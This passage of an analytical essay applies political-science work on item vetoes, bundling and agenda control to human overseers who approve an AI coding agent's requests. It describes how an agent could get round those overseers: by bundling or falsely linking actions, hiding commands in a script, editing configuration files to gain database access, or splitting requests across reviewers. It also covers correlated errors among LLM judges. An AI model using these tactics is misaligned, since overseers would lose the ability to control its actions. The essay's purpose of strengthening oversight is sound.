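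Other evidence suggests the power is worth little. Krol also reports Carter and Schap's findings that having the veto did not significantly improve a governor's chances of re-election or bring in more campaign money, and that governors who had it won national office less often. *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto* (2018) found that the item veto had very weak influence on state budgets, if any, in an analysis that considered minority governors and the legislature's ability to override. In the same year, the political scientist James Douglas, quoted by Fox and Polborn, summed up the research by writing that the item veto "appears to be a rather weak tool for controlling government spending". The title of his article refers to governors who used it to keep taxes higher and spend more.

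If an item veto causes more deadlock, budgets might also change less from year to year, even if average spending stays the same. Fox and Polborn cite Jo and Rothenberg (2020) on this question. Deadlock blocks changes the governor wants as well as those the governor opposes, so steadier budgets would not mean that the governor was winning.

### Striking an item or reducing it

The power to reduce an item may matter more than the power to strike it. Krol describes a study by Crain and Miller (1990), which found that an ordinary item veto made no difference to growth in state spending between fiscal years 1983–84 and 1985–86, but that spending grew more slowly in states where the governor could also reduce items. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Break Congress's Code of Silence on the Line-Item Veto*, which argued for giving the president more power over spending, put the difference in annual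 growth at almost 1.5 percent.

Romer and Rosenthal's budget model suggests why. Suppose a governor wants to spend 10 million on a programme, which would get nothing if she struck the item. The legislature can put 20 million in the bill, and a governor who can only strike items will accept it, because 20 is no further from her ideal than 0. If she can reduce the item, she will cut it to 10 million. The power to strike still limits her to accepting or rejecting the legislature's amount, while the power to reduce lets her choose a lower one.

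By the same reasoning, an overseer who can only approve or refuse database access might grant standing access for a task that needs only an hour of it. An overseer who can also limit the access to an hour avoids this problem. The coding example doesn't cover this option because it treats each action as all or nothing.

The evidence for the power to reduce items is weaker than the argument for it. Crain and Miller's result compares states over a short period. According to the Heritage Foundation, they also calculated that federal spending in 1988 would have been about $98 billion lower if the president had had the power since 1980. That estimate extrapolates from the states to the federal government, and from a short period to eight years. Holtz-Eakin found no significant differences between forms of item veto in his preliminary work, so he treated them all alike.

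Later estimates agree in direction with Crain and Miller's. The Independent Institute's *How States Can Control Their Spending* reports that an ordinary item veto lowers spending by $100 per resident and the power to reduce items lowers it by $451, both in 2008 dollars. The $100 figure appears to come from research by Besley and Case, whom a Mercatus Center chart credits for its estimate of the item veto's effect under divided government. *Political Institutions and Policy Choices* (Besley and Case, 2002), an earlier version of that research, re-examined previous findings using the same outcomes and years for each, which makes the results easier to compare. If the $100 applies only to divided government, it is consistent with Holtz-Eakin's finding that the veto matters mainly when a governor has a reason to use it. Comparing it with the $451 as if both described a typical year would then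 be misleading.

### The president's item veto

Congress gave the president a similar power in the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which took effect in 1997 and was due to expire in 2005. President Bill Clinton first used it on August 11, 1997, and Indridason counts 82 uses. The Supreme Court ruled the Act unconstitutional on June 25, 1998, in *Clinton v. City of New York*. The Act let the president sign a whole bill and then cancel parts of it. The Court held that this amounted to repealing parts of laws, which the Constitution does not allow a president to do alone.

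Indridason warns against drawing conclusions from such a short trial. Congress may not have known how actively Clinton would use the power or whether his vetoes would survive in court, so it had less reason than a state legislature to change what it put in bills. President George W. Bush asked for a new version in 2006 and again in 2007, but the Senate passed neither.

### Why the average effect is so small

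Legislatures adjusting their bills in advance would not explain why spending stayed the same, only why a governor rarely used the veto. In the coding example, the overseer with an item veto never strikes anything, yet the outcome changes from three actions to one. Governors also used the power often, so legislatures were still sending them many items they disliked. Indridason cites a study of ten states from 1973 to 1992 in which governors used it 425 times per state on average, ranging from zero to 1,350.

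Legislators may have included some of those items because they expected the governor to remove them. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida described the temptation in 1983, when Congress was debating an item veto for the president: "The President will take the heat. We will get the credit". If legislators add spending that governors then strike, there can be many vetoes but little change in total spending. A survey by Abney and Lauth, cited by Indridason, found more emphasis on pork in states with an item veto, which supports this explanation. But states with more pork might have had more reason to adopt the veto.

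An item veto may have had little effect in states that already limited each bill to a single subject, and more effect in states without such a rule. Holtz-Eakin did not include these rules in his model, so his results cannot show whether the effect differed between the two groups.

Fox and Polborn suggest that the parties may have been cooperating. If both sides get their good projects every year, spending is the same under either veto. Where only the item veto sustains cooperation, it can increase spending. In a summary of the paper, Fox and Polborn write that repeated play explains the weak results, but the model shows only that it could. If parties cooperated fully in every state, the type of veto should not matter even under divided government, but Holtz-Eakin's estimates suggest that it does. Cooperation in some states could still shrink the average effect. To detect it, researchers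 would need to know whether budgets contained projects for both parties, and total spending does not show this.

The simplest explanation is that the item veto has an effect only in certain situations. If it cut current spending by 10% in the 14% of cases where a governor had both a hostile legislature and the votes to prevent an override, and did nothing otherwise, the average cut would be 1.4%. Holtz-Eakin's comparison between states could not have detected a cut that small. His comparisons over time and Dearden and Husted's results fit this explanation better than the idea that the veto never matters.

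Even so, the studies do not show clearly what the veto caused. De Figueiredo (2003), in *Budget institutions and political insulation*, found in data from 1865 to 1994 that fiscal conservatives were the most likely to propose item vetoes. If their states were already thrifty, the veto would get credit for savings that had other causes. If they proposed it because they correctly expected later legislatures to spend more, the veto would look less effective than it was. Comparing a state with itself over time removes lasting differences between states, but voters who change which party controls the legislature may also have changed their minds about spending.

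An AI agent's overseer needs to be able to stop the unwanted actions and keep the useful ones, and the size of a budget is the wrong measure of that. Dearden and Husted's study comes closer to measuring it, as does *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion* (Abney and Lauth, 2002), which examined conditions and riders that legislatures write into spending bills. Some governors used the item veto to remove them. This did not necessarily reduce the number that legislatures wrote, but it gave governors some protection for their own budgets. A study of total spending alone could miss that benefit.

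It could also miss how the legislature responds to the veto. Holtz-Eakin noted that a legislature can put spending the governor wants and spending the governor opposes in the same budget line, so that an item veto cannot separate them. He suggested checking whether budgets have fewer lines in states where the governor can use the veto effectively.

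## Who decides what counts as one item

An item veto lets an overseer reject only whole items. If the proposer decides where one item ends and the next begins, it can weaken the veto by making the items larger.

In the coding example, an agent that lists the repair, the rewrite and the database access as three items gets only the repair. If it instead declares that the rewrite and the access are preconditions of the repair, the overseer can still strike either one but would then lose the repair too, so the practical choice is all three or nothing. An overseer who believes the declaration accepts all three. The overseer then gets 0 and the agent gets 14, as under a package veto, even though the overseer still has an item veto.

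Legislatures can write a declaration like this into a bill as a linking clause, which voids one item if the governor strikes another. In principle, such a clause could help both sides. Linking the repair, the rewrite and the tests would let each side get 9, a bargain the item veto otherwise prevents. But an agent that chooses the links itself will link the three actions that give it 14.

### How legislatures enlarge an item

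Shortly before the president's item veto took effect, Fisher (1996) described for Congress how state legislatures had weakened their governors' vetoes. Legislatures did this more often when one party controlled the legislature and another held the governorship.

The simplest method of bundling is a lump sum. The Texas legislature first drafted a two-year budget for the attorney general's department as 18 items, then merged them into a single appropriation of $83,160. In 1911 a justice of the state supreme court wrote that the legislature could do this even if its purpose was to stop the governor from cutting any part of the sum.

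Other courts disagreed about how far a bill's wording could limit the governor's veto. In Oklahoma, also in 1911, the legislature gave the state university $285,810.23 and then "apportioned" the money among specific purposes. The court held that the governor could veto only the total. In Illinois in 1917, a bill gave a total of $153,150 and an amount for each of 44 purposes. The court let the governor strike individual purposes, because treating the total as the only item would have nullified his veto.

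A budget analyst in Kansas told Fisher that governors there accept lump sums because state agencies can then move money around during the year. This flexibility gives governors more discretion because they run the agencies that spend the money. The overseer of a coding agent probably would not get the same advantage, because a vague item such as "set up whatever access the repair needs" gives the discretion to the agent, which both proposes the work and carries it out.

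A legislature can also keep the details out of the bill. In Michigan, the governor threatened to veto a provision that waived college tuition for Native Americans. The legislature moved the money into another account and agreed by letter with the agency's head that the agency would use it for the waivers. The governor then had no wording to strike. A coding agent could do something similar by putting several commands in a script and asking to run it, if the approval request showed only the file's name.

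Fisher thought Congress might adapt in the same way. The new law let the president cancel items listed in committee reports, so committees might list them in the Congressional Record or on plain paper instead. Agencies would know that ignoring the list could hurt them later.

The method closest to the coding example is to combine spending the governor wants with spending the governor dislikes in a single dollar amount. This is hard to police because some purposes belong together. In 1914 an Illinois court let the legislature fund the building and maintenance of state roads as one item because the two were too closely related to need separate items. A governor who wanted to maintain the old roads without building new ones would have had to approve both or veto both.

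Legislators can also attach a condition to the money. A governor who cannot strike the condition separately must accept it or give up the money. State courts had argued about such conditions for nearly a century when Fisher wrote. Florida amended its constitution in the legislature's favour, so that a governor who vetoes a restriction must also veto the appropriation it restricts. Florida's courts then worried that legislators could hide an appropriation "inside a mass of proviso language".

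Finally, a legislature may be able to fund a programme by a route the item veto does not cover. In 1936 a Wisconsin court held that the governor could not use his item veto on a revenue bill, even though the bill set up a fund for spending. In 1972 an Ohio court took the opposite approach. It let the governor veto a procedure for reimbursing lawyers, although the section named no sum, because the legislature could have paid for the same thing with an ordinary appropriation. Similarly, if an agent's commands needed approval but its edits to configuration files did not, it might get around its overseer by editing a file to give itself database access.

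### Alaska's all-or-nothing energy projects

In 2011 the Alaska Senate openly tried to link a large part of a budget together. High oil prices had given the state a surplus, and its leaders disagreed about how to use it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *In Alaska, High Oil Prices Spark an Unusual Budget Fight* (2011), Governor Sean Parnell wanted to cut taxes on oil companies by about $2 billion a year, and the House narrowly agreed. A coalition of ten Democrats and six Republicans controlled the Senate, which would not pass the cut without more information. Senators wanted to spend money on power lines, pipelines and hydroelectric plants.

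Donaldson (2011) reported in *Senate Passes Capital Projects Budget* that on May 10 the Senate passed a $2.7 billion bill for construction and other capital projects, with wording meant to protect its energy projects from selective vetoes. Parnell could strike or reduce any item. Donaldson also reported that Parnell had threatened to veto projects favoured by the people who had blocked his tax cut. The attorney general, John Burns, said he had seen no sign of a retaliatory veto.

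Senators could not count on overriding a veto. According to the minutes of a May 11 hearing (Alaska State Legislature, 2011), an override took three quarters of all 60 legislators, or 45 votes. The committee's chair could remember only one override in his nine years there. A lawyer for the state said that when he last saw a comparison, published in about 1993, no other state had a threshold that high.

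By then the Senate's linking clause covered 105 projects in about 20 budget items, worth an estimated $454 million, or roughly a quarter of the unrestricted state money in the Senate's bill. An earlier version had covered $399 million, according to McBeath and Corbin (2012), in *The Outlier State*. That version also made $100 million of the governor's own projects conditional on an average oil price above $150 a barrel, which oil had not reached in 2011.

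The linking clause made each energy appropriation depend on the enactment of all the others "without reduction of any appropriation". The smallest was $20,000 for a renewable energy study at a wastewater plant in Sitka, and the largest was $65.7 million for the Susitna dam. If Parnell had taken a dollar from the Sitka study, the dam would have lost its money too, so the clause removed his power to reduce items as well as his power to strike them. This put some pressure on him because, as Pew Charitable Trusts noted, he probably wanted at least some of the projects.

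The Senate expected a legal challenge, so it added a back-up clause that would void all the energy appropriations if a court found the linking clause invalid. The governor could therefore lose every project even after winning in court.

Burns (2011), in *Sections 4, 36 and 37, CSSB 46(FIN) Contingency, Non-severability, and Legislative Intent*, advised the governor that both clauses were unconstitutional. The linking clause took away his power under the state constitution to veto individual items, and the back-up clause was meant to achieve the same result through a court. Burns expected a court to remove both clauses and leave the appropriations and any vetoes in place.

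He also argued that linking put the Senate's own projects at risk. Anyone who opposed a single project could challenge the linking clause and stop all of them if the challenge succeeded. Until a court ruled, builders and lenders could not rely on the money. The Senate later narrowed the back-up clause so that it applied only if the governor had vetoed a linked item and the legislature had failed to override him. A lawyer for the legislature told the May hearing that, after this change, outsiders alone could no longer use the clause to stop a project.

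Doug Gardner, who directed the legislature's legal services, thought the question was harder than Burns did. The governor could still accept or veto the whole group, and courts had allowed some conditions that linked one appropriation to another. Gardner thought a court would probably allow a link between a dam and its power line, but probably not one that covered the entire capital budget. He thought the energy projects fell between these two cases, closer to the second. In the law review article *The Item Veto and the Threat of Appropriations Bundling in Alaska*, Passarello (2013) later agreed with Burns that both clauses would have been invalid.

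No court had to decide, because the House removed the linking clause. According to Fox News' *Alaska House Adjourns Early*, the House passed its version late on a Friday and adjourned the next day, three days before the session was due to end. It sent the bill to the Senate only after adjourning. The Senate could no longer negotiate, so it accepted the House's bill rather than leave the state without a capital budget. Senators had tried to force the same kind of all-or-nothing choice on the governor over 105 projects. McBeath and Corbin report that the Senate had earlier held back its own bill to put the House in that position, and had already shown it was willing to drop the protective wording.

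In late June, Parnell cut about $400 million from the capital budget. McBeath and Corbin write that observers thought few if any of the cuts were vindictive. KTNA's *Governor cuts $412 million out of state budget* (2011) reported that he kept the money for the Susitna dam and $28.5 million for a hydroelectric project in Sitka, but took $6 million from a geothermal project at Mount Spurr. Under the Senate's clause, a single cut like that to a linked project would have cancelled the whole group.

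We cannot tell from this whether a linking clause would have made Parnell accept projects he disliked, because the House stopped the clause and he never had to choose. An AI agent normally does not need a second chamber to agree to its proposals.

### When a court can redraw the boundaries

The Washington Supreme Court has ruled several times on who sets the boundaries of an item. The state's governor can veto whole sections of any bill and, in budget bills, smaller "appropriation items". In 1994 the legislature passed a bill in which one section had 103 numbered subsections, each repealing an existing act or a section of state law. Governor Mike Lowry vetoed two of the subsections. The legislature sued, arguing that he had to veto the whole section or none of it.

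The court upheld the governor's veto in 1997. *Washington State Legislature v. Lowry* (FindLaw) says courts accept the legislature's division of a bill unless it is "obviously designed to circumvent the Governor's veto power". The evidence in this case was unusually clear because each subsection repealed something that had once been a separate section, so the court could compare the bill's divisions with existing ones. An overseer reviewing a coding agent's request will often have no earlier version to compare it with.

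In 1980 the court held that judges could decide what counted as a section, but in 1988 it held that the legislature's label was final. The 1997 majority said it was only refining the 1988 rule, but a dissenting justice said the majority had abandoned that rule and replaced it with an unworkable test. The majority deliberately left manipulation undefined because it thought a precise definition would be more likely to provide "guidelines for evasion". Leaving the term undefined makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest legislature to predict which boundaries the court will accept.

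Lowry had also vetoed conditions on spending. One, attached to the State Patrol's $145.6 million budget for field operations, limited which officers could have official cars. The court doubted that any governor would give up that budget over the use of cars. It also found it hard to imagine that the legislature would want the patrol to lose its money if the governor vetoed the condition. It therefore let Lowry strike the condition and leave the money.

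If the legislature had reserved a sum "solely" for one purpose, however, the governor also removed the money by striking that provision. This cut $171,000 from one budget of about $41.5 million. One justice agreed with the majority about sections but thought it was wrong to let the governor strike conditions that mentioned no money, because the constitution let governors strike appropriation items and these conditions appropriated nothing.

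In 2025, Governor Bob Ferguson vetoed two subsections of a tax bill section that repealed several tax preferences (Makings, 2025, *The limits of the veto power*). Makings thinks the veto would probably survive a challenge because the circumstances resemble those of the Lowry case. In another tax bill, Ferguson could not veto the sales tax on advertising and accept it on other services, because the legislature had put them in the same section. The Lowry rule seems to help when a legislature has obviously moved a section's boundaries, but much less when the section was broad from the start.

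### A veto fine enough to write new law

Letting the vetoer ignore a proposer's boundaries creates the opposite danger, that the vetoer can rewrite the proposal. In 1973 Washington's governor, Daniel Evans, completely rewrote parts of a landlord and tenant law by vetoing pieces of it. The state supreme court ruled in 1977 that a governor could use the veto to stop part of an act from becoming law, but not to reach a result the legislature had not intended.

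The difference is hard to apply because removing a condition both prevents something and creates something new. By 1984 the Washington court had given up trying to separate "negative" vetoes from "affirmative" ones. In a passage Fisher quotes, the dissent in a Wisconsin case that influenced this decision warned that such tests would draw courts into "disingenuous semantic games".

Wisconsin has gone much further in letting governors edit bills. Since 1930 its constitution has let the governor approve an appropriation bill "in whole or in part", and the courts have interpreted "part" very broadly. In 1978 the state supreme court upheld a veto of conditions because what remained was a complete and workable bill that the legislature could have passed itself. Governors later struck individual letters to make new words, which voters banned in 1990, and joined pieces of separate sentences, which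 voters banned in 2008.

Neither ban mentioned digits. Wisconsin's 2023 budget let school districts raise an extra $325 per pupil in the 2023–24 school year and again in 2024–25. Governor Tony Evers struck words, digits and a hyphen so that the increases would continue every year until 2425. In *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025), the state Supreme Court upheld his veto 4–3. It held that the ban on striking letters did not cover digits, and that the constitution set no limit on how long a partial veto's changes could last.

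The veto also changed the status quo for later bargaining, which gave Evers some of a proposer's power. Under the original text, the increases would have ended after two years unless the legislature and the governor agreed to continue them. Under the edited text, they continue for four centuries unless the legislature passes a new law, which a governor can veto.

A second ruling that year showed a limit to this power. The legislature had set aside $50 million in the budget for a reading programme and kept the money under the control of its finance committee. It then passed a separate bill about how the state would handle the funding, and Evers struck parts of that bill. The court ruled unanimously that he could not do so, because the partial veto covers only appropriation bills and this bill did not itself appropriate any money. The outcome resembles the Wisconsin ruling of 1936 and suggests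 that a legislature can protect the details of a programme by putting them and the money in separate bills.

An overseer who edits an agent's request is in a different legal position from a governor. The company can usually give the agent any instruction it likes, so the overseer is not taking over anyone else's power. The risk is that the edited request does something nobody has thought through. Suppose an agent asks to "delete the old records after checking that the copy is complete". An overseer who strikes the last seven words to save time has written a new and more dangerous instruction, even though a Wisconsin court might call it complete and workable.

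### Real and manufactured dependence

Some actions do have to go together, and an agent that says so may be helping its overseer. Fisher reports that a Virginia court proposed a test in 1940, holding that an item was something a governor could remove from a bill without affecting the other provisions.

The Alaska hearing produced examples of both kinds of link. Gardner described the Snettisham hydroelectric project, which consisted of a dam, a transmission line, an undersea cable and a distribution centre. Nobody would want the dam without the cable. Burns accepted that linking two items could make sense when neither had any value without the other. The final budget also sensibly made about $14.7 million for a school in Kivalina conditional on the community first moving to a place where the state could build the school safely, according to the Alaska Department of Law (2011).

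The Senate's bill described the 105 energy projects as "all necessary to achieve a statewide balance", but a wind project in western Alaska would work just as well if the governor struck a power line elsewhere. Gardner suggested that a fair distribution among regions might count as a connection. That connection would be between legislators who supported each other's projects, which is a logroll. The final bill kept the phrase about balance, but the department treated it as a statement of intent that did not affect how agencies spent the money.

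The Snettisham items, by contrast, are not separable. This matters for an item veto. For example, an agent might propose to back up a company's data and then move it to a new system. The backup is worth −1 point because it takes time and storage. The move is worth 6 points with a backup, but −9 on average without one because the data might be lost.

| Steps the overseer approves | Value to the overseer |
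|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Backup only | −1 |
| Move only | −9 |
| Backup and move | 5 |

The backup is worth −1 by itself and 14 when the move goes ahead, because the move scores 5 with the backup and −9 without it. An overseer who compares all four rows will approve both steps. An overseer who approves the move but strikes the backup as unnecessary gets −9, which is worse than refusing the whole plan. One who judges each step on its own will strike both and miss out on 5 points. A package veto or an honest linking clause would have prevented both mistakes.

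The problem gets worse when several people decide. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that when voters' preferences on one issue depend on the outcomes of others, voting on each issue separately can produce an outcome that everyone ranks last. Suppose three reviewers vote on three changes to a system that can cope with any two of them but not all three. Each reviewer prefers a different pair and votes for the two changes in it. Every change gets two votes out of three, so all three pass and the system fails.

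Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998), in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections*, found that the winning combination may be one that nobody voted for. With 13 voters and three proposals, for example, three voters might want only the first proposal, three only the second and three only the third. Of the other four, one might want all three proposals and the rest might each want a different pair. Every proposal would then lose by seven votes to six, so nothing would pass, although no voter wanted that. The paper also describes a real case in California, where no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. Such results may not matter if people care about each proposal separately, but they can matter a great deal if the proposals interact. A company could have the same problem if different people approved different steps of an agent's plan.

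An overseer therefore has to distinguish real dependence from dependence that the agent has manufactured, rather than refuse every link. An agent could falsely claim that the repair needs the rewrite, or it could make the repair depend on the rewrite, for example by having it use functions that exist only in the rewritten module.

The Virginia test can expose a false claim that the repair depends on the rewrite, because the overseer can remove the rewrite and see that the repair still works. The test fails when the agent has built the dependence into the code, since removing the rewrite then causes damage. The overseer needs to know whether the agent could have written a repair that worked with the old module. The Washington court could ask a similar question because it knew how the 103 repealed laws had been divided before. An overseer may have to get someone to write the alternative repair,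 or at least to estimate how difficult it would be.

A claim can be effective even if the overseer doubts it. Suppose the agent says that the repair needs both the rewrite and the access, and the overseer gives this a probability *p* of being true. Accepting all three actions is worth 0, as is refusing them all. If the overseer strikes the rewrite and the access, the repair works and is worth 6 if the claim is false, but the incomplete repair does *d* points of damage if the claim is true. Striking them is worth 6(1 − *p*) − *dp* on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 6/(6 + *d*).

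If an incomplete repair would do no harm, the overseer should strike the other two actions unless it is certain that the agent's claim is true. If the damage would be 6 points, it should strike them only if it thinks the claim is less than 50% likely to be true. At 54 points, the threshold falls to 10%. An agent working on a critical system could therefore get unwanted actions approved with a claim the overseer thinks is probably false. Trying the repair alone on a copy of the system would remove most of this advantage, because a failure there would do very little harm.

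## Splitting actions and recombining them

An agent that decides what counts as one item can make items smaller as well as larger. It could ask for an hour of database access instead of standing access, or offer to rewrite half a module. It could then put the pieces into different requests, each alongside a different thing the overseer wants.

Splitting and recombining actions gains the agent little against a single overseer who knows what each piece is worth, as long as those values are additive. An overseer with a package veto accepts a request only if it is worth at least 0 to them. However the agent divides its actions among requests, the accepted ones therefore add up to at least 0, and the agent could have got the same result by putting them all in one request. Dividing actions, such as writing only a fifth of the tests, only helps the agent use up the surplus that whole actions would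 leave the overseer.

When several overseers decide by vote, this lower limit disappears.

### Passing a plan that every voter opposes

In *Slicing and Bundling*, Câmara and Eguia (2017) model a proposer who can cut policies into parts and combine the parts into bills. Half of a policy gives each voter half the payoff of the whole. The voters know all the payoffs, think ahead, and accept or reject each bill in turn.

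In the paper's first example, three voters decide by majority on education, gun control and taxes. Each policy is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the others.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education alone | +3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Education and gun control | +1 | +1 | −4 | 2 |
| All three policies | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | 2 |
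| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 |

If the proposer introduces the policies one at a time, they all fail. If she joins two whole policies, those two pass, but the third fails on its own. She gets all three by cutting each policy in half and making three bills out of the halves. A different pair of voters passes each bill. Every voter gains half a point from two of the bills and loses 2 points from the other, for a total of −1. A single bill containing all three policies would have given every voter the same total, and they would have rejected it unanimously.

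The voters can foresee this, but none of them can prevent it alone. If voter 1 rejects the first bill, she gives up half a point, and the bill that takes 2 points from her still passes. Two voters could block all three bills by agreeing to reject them, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement and join the third voter in passing one.

Câmara and Eguia prove that something similar happens whenever voters would reject the whole platform but pass some part of it. If a bill needs *q* votes out of *n*, and *q* is less than *n*, at least *n* − *q* + 1 voters end up no better off than under the status quo. Under majority rule, that is a majority of the voters. If *q* voters were strictly better off, the proposer could add more of her platform and still win.

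She never needs more bills than the number of policies, or the number of smallest possible winning coalitions plus one, whichever is smaller. A panel of five that decides by majority has ten such coalitions, so eleven bills are enough however many policies there are. A limit on the number of requests would therefore have to be low to make any difference.

### Unanimity or a limit of one bill

The proposer can exploit voters even when they rank the policies in the same order. In another of Câmara and Eguia's examples, either of two voters can pass a bill. Education is worth 2 to both voters. Gun control is worth −1 to voter 1 and −3 to voter 2, and the tax policy is worth −6 to voter 1 and −5 to voter 2. The proposer values each policy at 1. She offers voter 1 half of the education policy in return for gun control, and offers voter 2 the other half in return for part of the tax policy.

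The first row below is Câmara and Eguia's solution. The other rows follow from the same payoffs under stricter rules.

| Rule | What passes | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of bills, one vote needed | education, gun control, 1/5 of taxes | −0.2 | −2 | 2.2 |
| One bill, one vote needed | education, gun control, 1/6 of taxes | 0 | −1.83 | 2.17 |
| Any number of bills, both votes needed | education, 2/3 of gun control | +1.33 | 0 | 1.67 |

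Câmara and Eguia prove that when voters rank policies the same way, including which policies are better than nothing, switching to unanimity or to a limit of one bill leaves no voter worse off. Under unanimity, every bill must leave every voter at least as well off as before, so the proposer cannot use one voter's support to harm another. With only one bill, she cannot win over different voters with different bills. In this example, unanimity helps the voters much more than the one-bill limit does.

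Câmara and Eguia see the result about the limit as an argument for omnibus bills, but it only shows that one bundle is better for these voters than several. If each bill could contain only one policy, education alone would pass and both voters would get 2.

The one-bill limit also does not help everyone when voters rank policies differently. In the first example, the proposer's best single bill contains all of education, all of gun control and half of the tax policy. Voters 1 and 2 get 0 and pass it, while voter 3 gets −2.5, worse than the −1 she got from the three bills. Requiring unanimity would protect all three voters because each policy harms them more in total than it benefits them, so no bill could satisfy everyone.

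Unanimity is a less reliable safeguard when voters have private information. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studies a proposer who keeps making offers to such voters until they accept one. Requiring more votes can then allow the proposer to take more.

### Sorting whole issues into groups

A proposer who cannot split policies can still influence the outcome a lot by choosing which ones to combine. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) describes an agenda-setter who has no vote and wants the unpopular outcome on every issue. He knows every voter's opinions and can group the issues however he likes, but each issue must go whole into exactly one group. Every voter cares equally about all the issues and supports a group if they agree with more than half of it.

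Jones and his colleagues used answers from a 2020 survey of American voters to create 1,000 committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven others. The committees voted on eleven issues, including immigration, free trade and a ban on assault-style weapons. A computer can check all 678,570 ways to divide eleven issues into groups. In every committee, at least one grouping produced the unpopular outcome on most of the issues, usually seven or eight. In the worst case it was ten, and *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy* (Jones and Christakis, 2025) reports that this took grouping the issues into only three bills.

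In that case, the agenda-setter won by getting the committee to reject popular proposals. An AI agent would more often want approval for unpopular ones, but the model treats both the same way. The results measure how often a hostile agenda-setter with complete information could succeed. Random groupings usually did the majority some good. The researchers also excluded the four issues with the most agreement and anyone who was neutral on any remaining issue, which probably made the committees more divided than the public.

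We can learn little about support for individual measures from the size of the vote for a bundle. By the paper's formula, 18 of 21 voters could approve a bundle of fifteen measures even if none had majority support. Unanimous approval would guarantee majority support for only two of them.

Splitting a plan can also reverse a refusal. Suppose seven reviewers consider a plan with two halves. Three of them like the first half but dislike the second slightly more, three feel the opposite way, and one likes both. They reject the plan by six votes to one, but if the proposer submits the halves separately, each passes by four votes to three. When Jones and colleagues randomly split random bundles in two, the split reversed the result on every issue in about 3% to 9% of cases.

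### Choosing each proposal after seeing the last vote

The proposers in these two models choose all their bills before voting starts, but an AI agent can often wait for an answer before choosing its next request. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can help a proposer. In its model, each proposal competes with the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The policy that wins the last round takes effect. The proposer cannot commit to future proposals, and the voters think ahead.

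Their main example has four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and works with the following preferences.

| Player | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Proposer | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

The status quo is *z*, which all three voters prefer to *w*. With three rounds, the proposer still gets *w* by proposing *y*, then *x*, then *w*, because a majority approves each proposal.

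Working backwards from the last round shows why. In that round, the proposer will offer her favourite among the policies that can beat the default, which is *y* if the default is *z*, *x* if it is *y*, and *w* if it is *x*. If two rounds are left and the default is still *z*, she proposes *y*. Accepting it leads to *x* and refusing it leads to *y*, so voters 1 and 2 accept. In the first of three rounds, then, refusing *y* leads to *x*, while accepting it leads to *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept, and the voters never get a chance to choose *z*.

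With only one round, the proposer would get *y*. If she had to fix her proposals in advance, she would get *x*. If there were no deadline, she would again get only *y*, because the voters would refuse to move from *y* to *x*, knowing that she would go on to *w*. A proposer in this position benefits from several rounds and a firm deadline, and might invent a deadline if there isn't one.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer gets her favourite policy from any starting point if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in their spatial model if the policies vary along at least three dimensions. The proposer therefore has a reason to add issues to the discussion, even ones on which she already has what she wants.

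The condition also holds if the proposer can move benefits from one voter to another. In that case, if a proposal needs *q* out of *n* votes, she needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For a panel of five, that is three rounds if three members must approve and five rounds if four must. The result does not apply if all five must approve, because she makes progress by taking something from one voter and sharing it with the others, and a voter with a veto would refuse.

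A series of offers can still work against a single vetoer whose preferences the proposer does not know, a case that Primo's result about repeated offers does not cover. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), the proposer can begin with a modest offer that only a vetoer with modest aims would accept. A refusal suggests that the vetoer would accept something larger, so the proposer asks for more.

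Letting more participants make proposals is another way to limit this power. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure in which each participant chooses either to propose or to vote. If everyone knows how preferences are distributed, the procedure needs only one round of voting to select the option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

### Panels of reviewers

None of these voting models involves AI agents, so applying them to a panel that reviews an agent's requests is an inference. If one reviewer cared mainly about reliability, another about security and another about cost, their scores could easily resemble the payoffs in Câmara and Eguia's first example. An agent that needed two approvals could then win each vote with a different pair of reviewers. Giving every reviewer a veto would prevent this, but it would also let any one of them block useful work.

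Unlike a legislature, a company can tell its reviewers to pool their scores. In the example, each policy scores 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 in total, so a panel that added up its scores would refuse all three half-and-half bills. Pooling requires the scores to be comparable, and one point of security risk may not equal one point of cost.

If reviewers all want the same thing, the agent has no disagreement to exploit. They vote like a single overseer, so the requests they accept cannot add up to a loss unless the reviewers misjudge those requests. However, similar reviewers may also make the same mistakes.

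*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides direct evidence of this for language models. It tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

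Kohli estimates that a panel of *k* models is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation between the models' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, in which ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

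These models judged text rather than an agent's requests, and they are less capable than the best models of late 2026. Still, shared errors would weaken a unanimity rule too. If three reviewers each miss one harmful request in ten, all three will miss the same one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if their errors always coincide.

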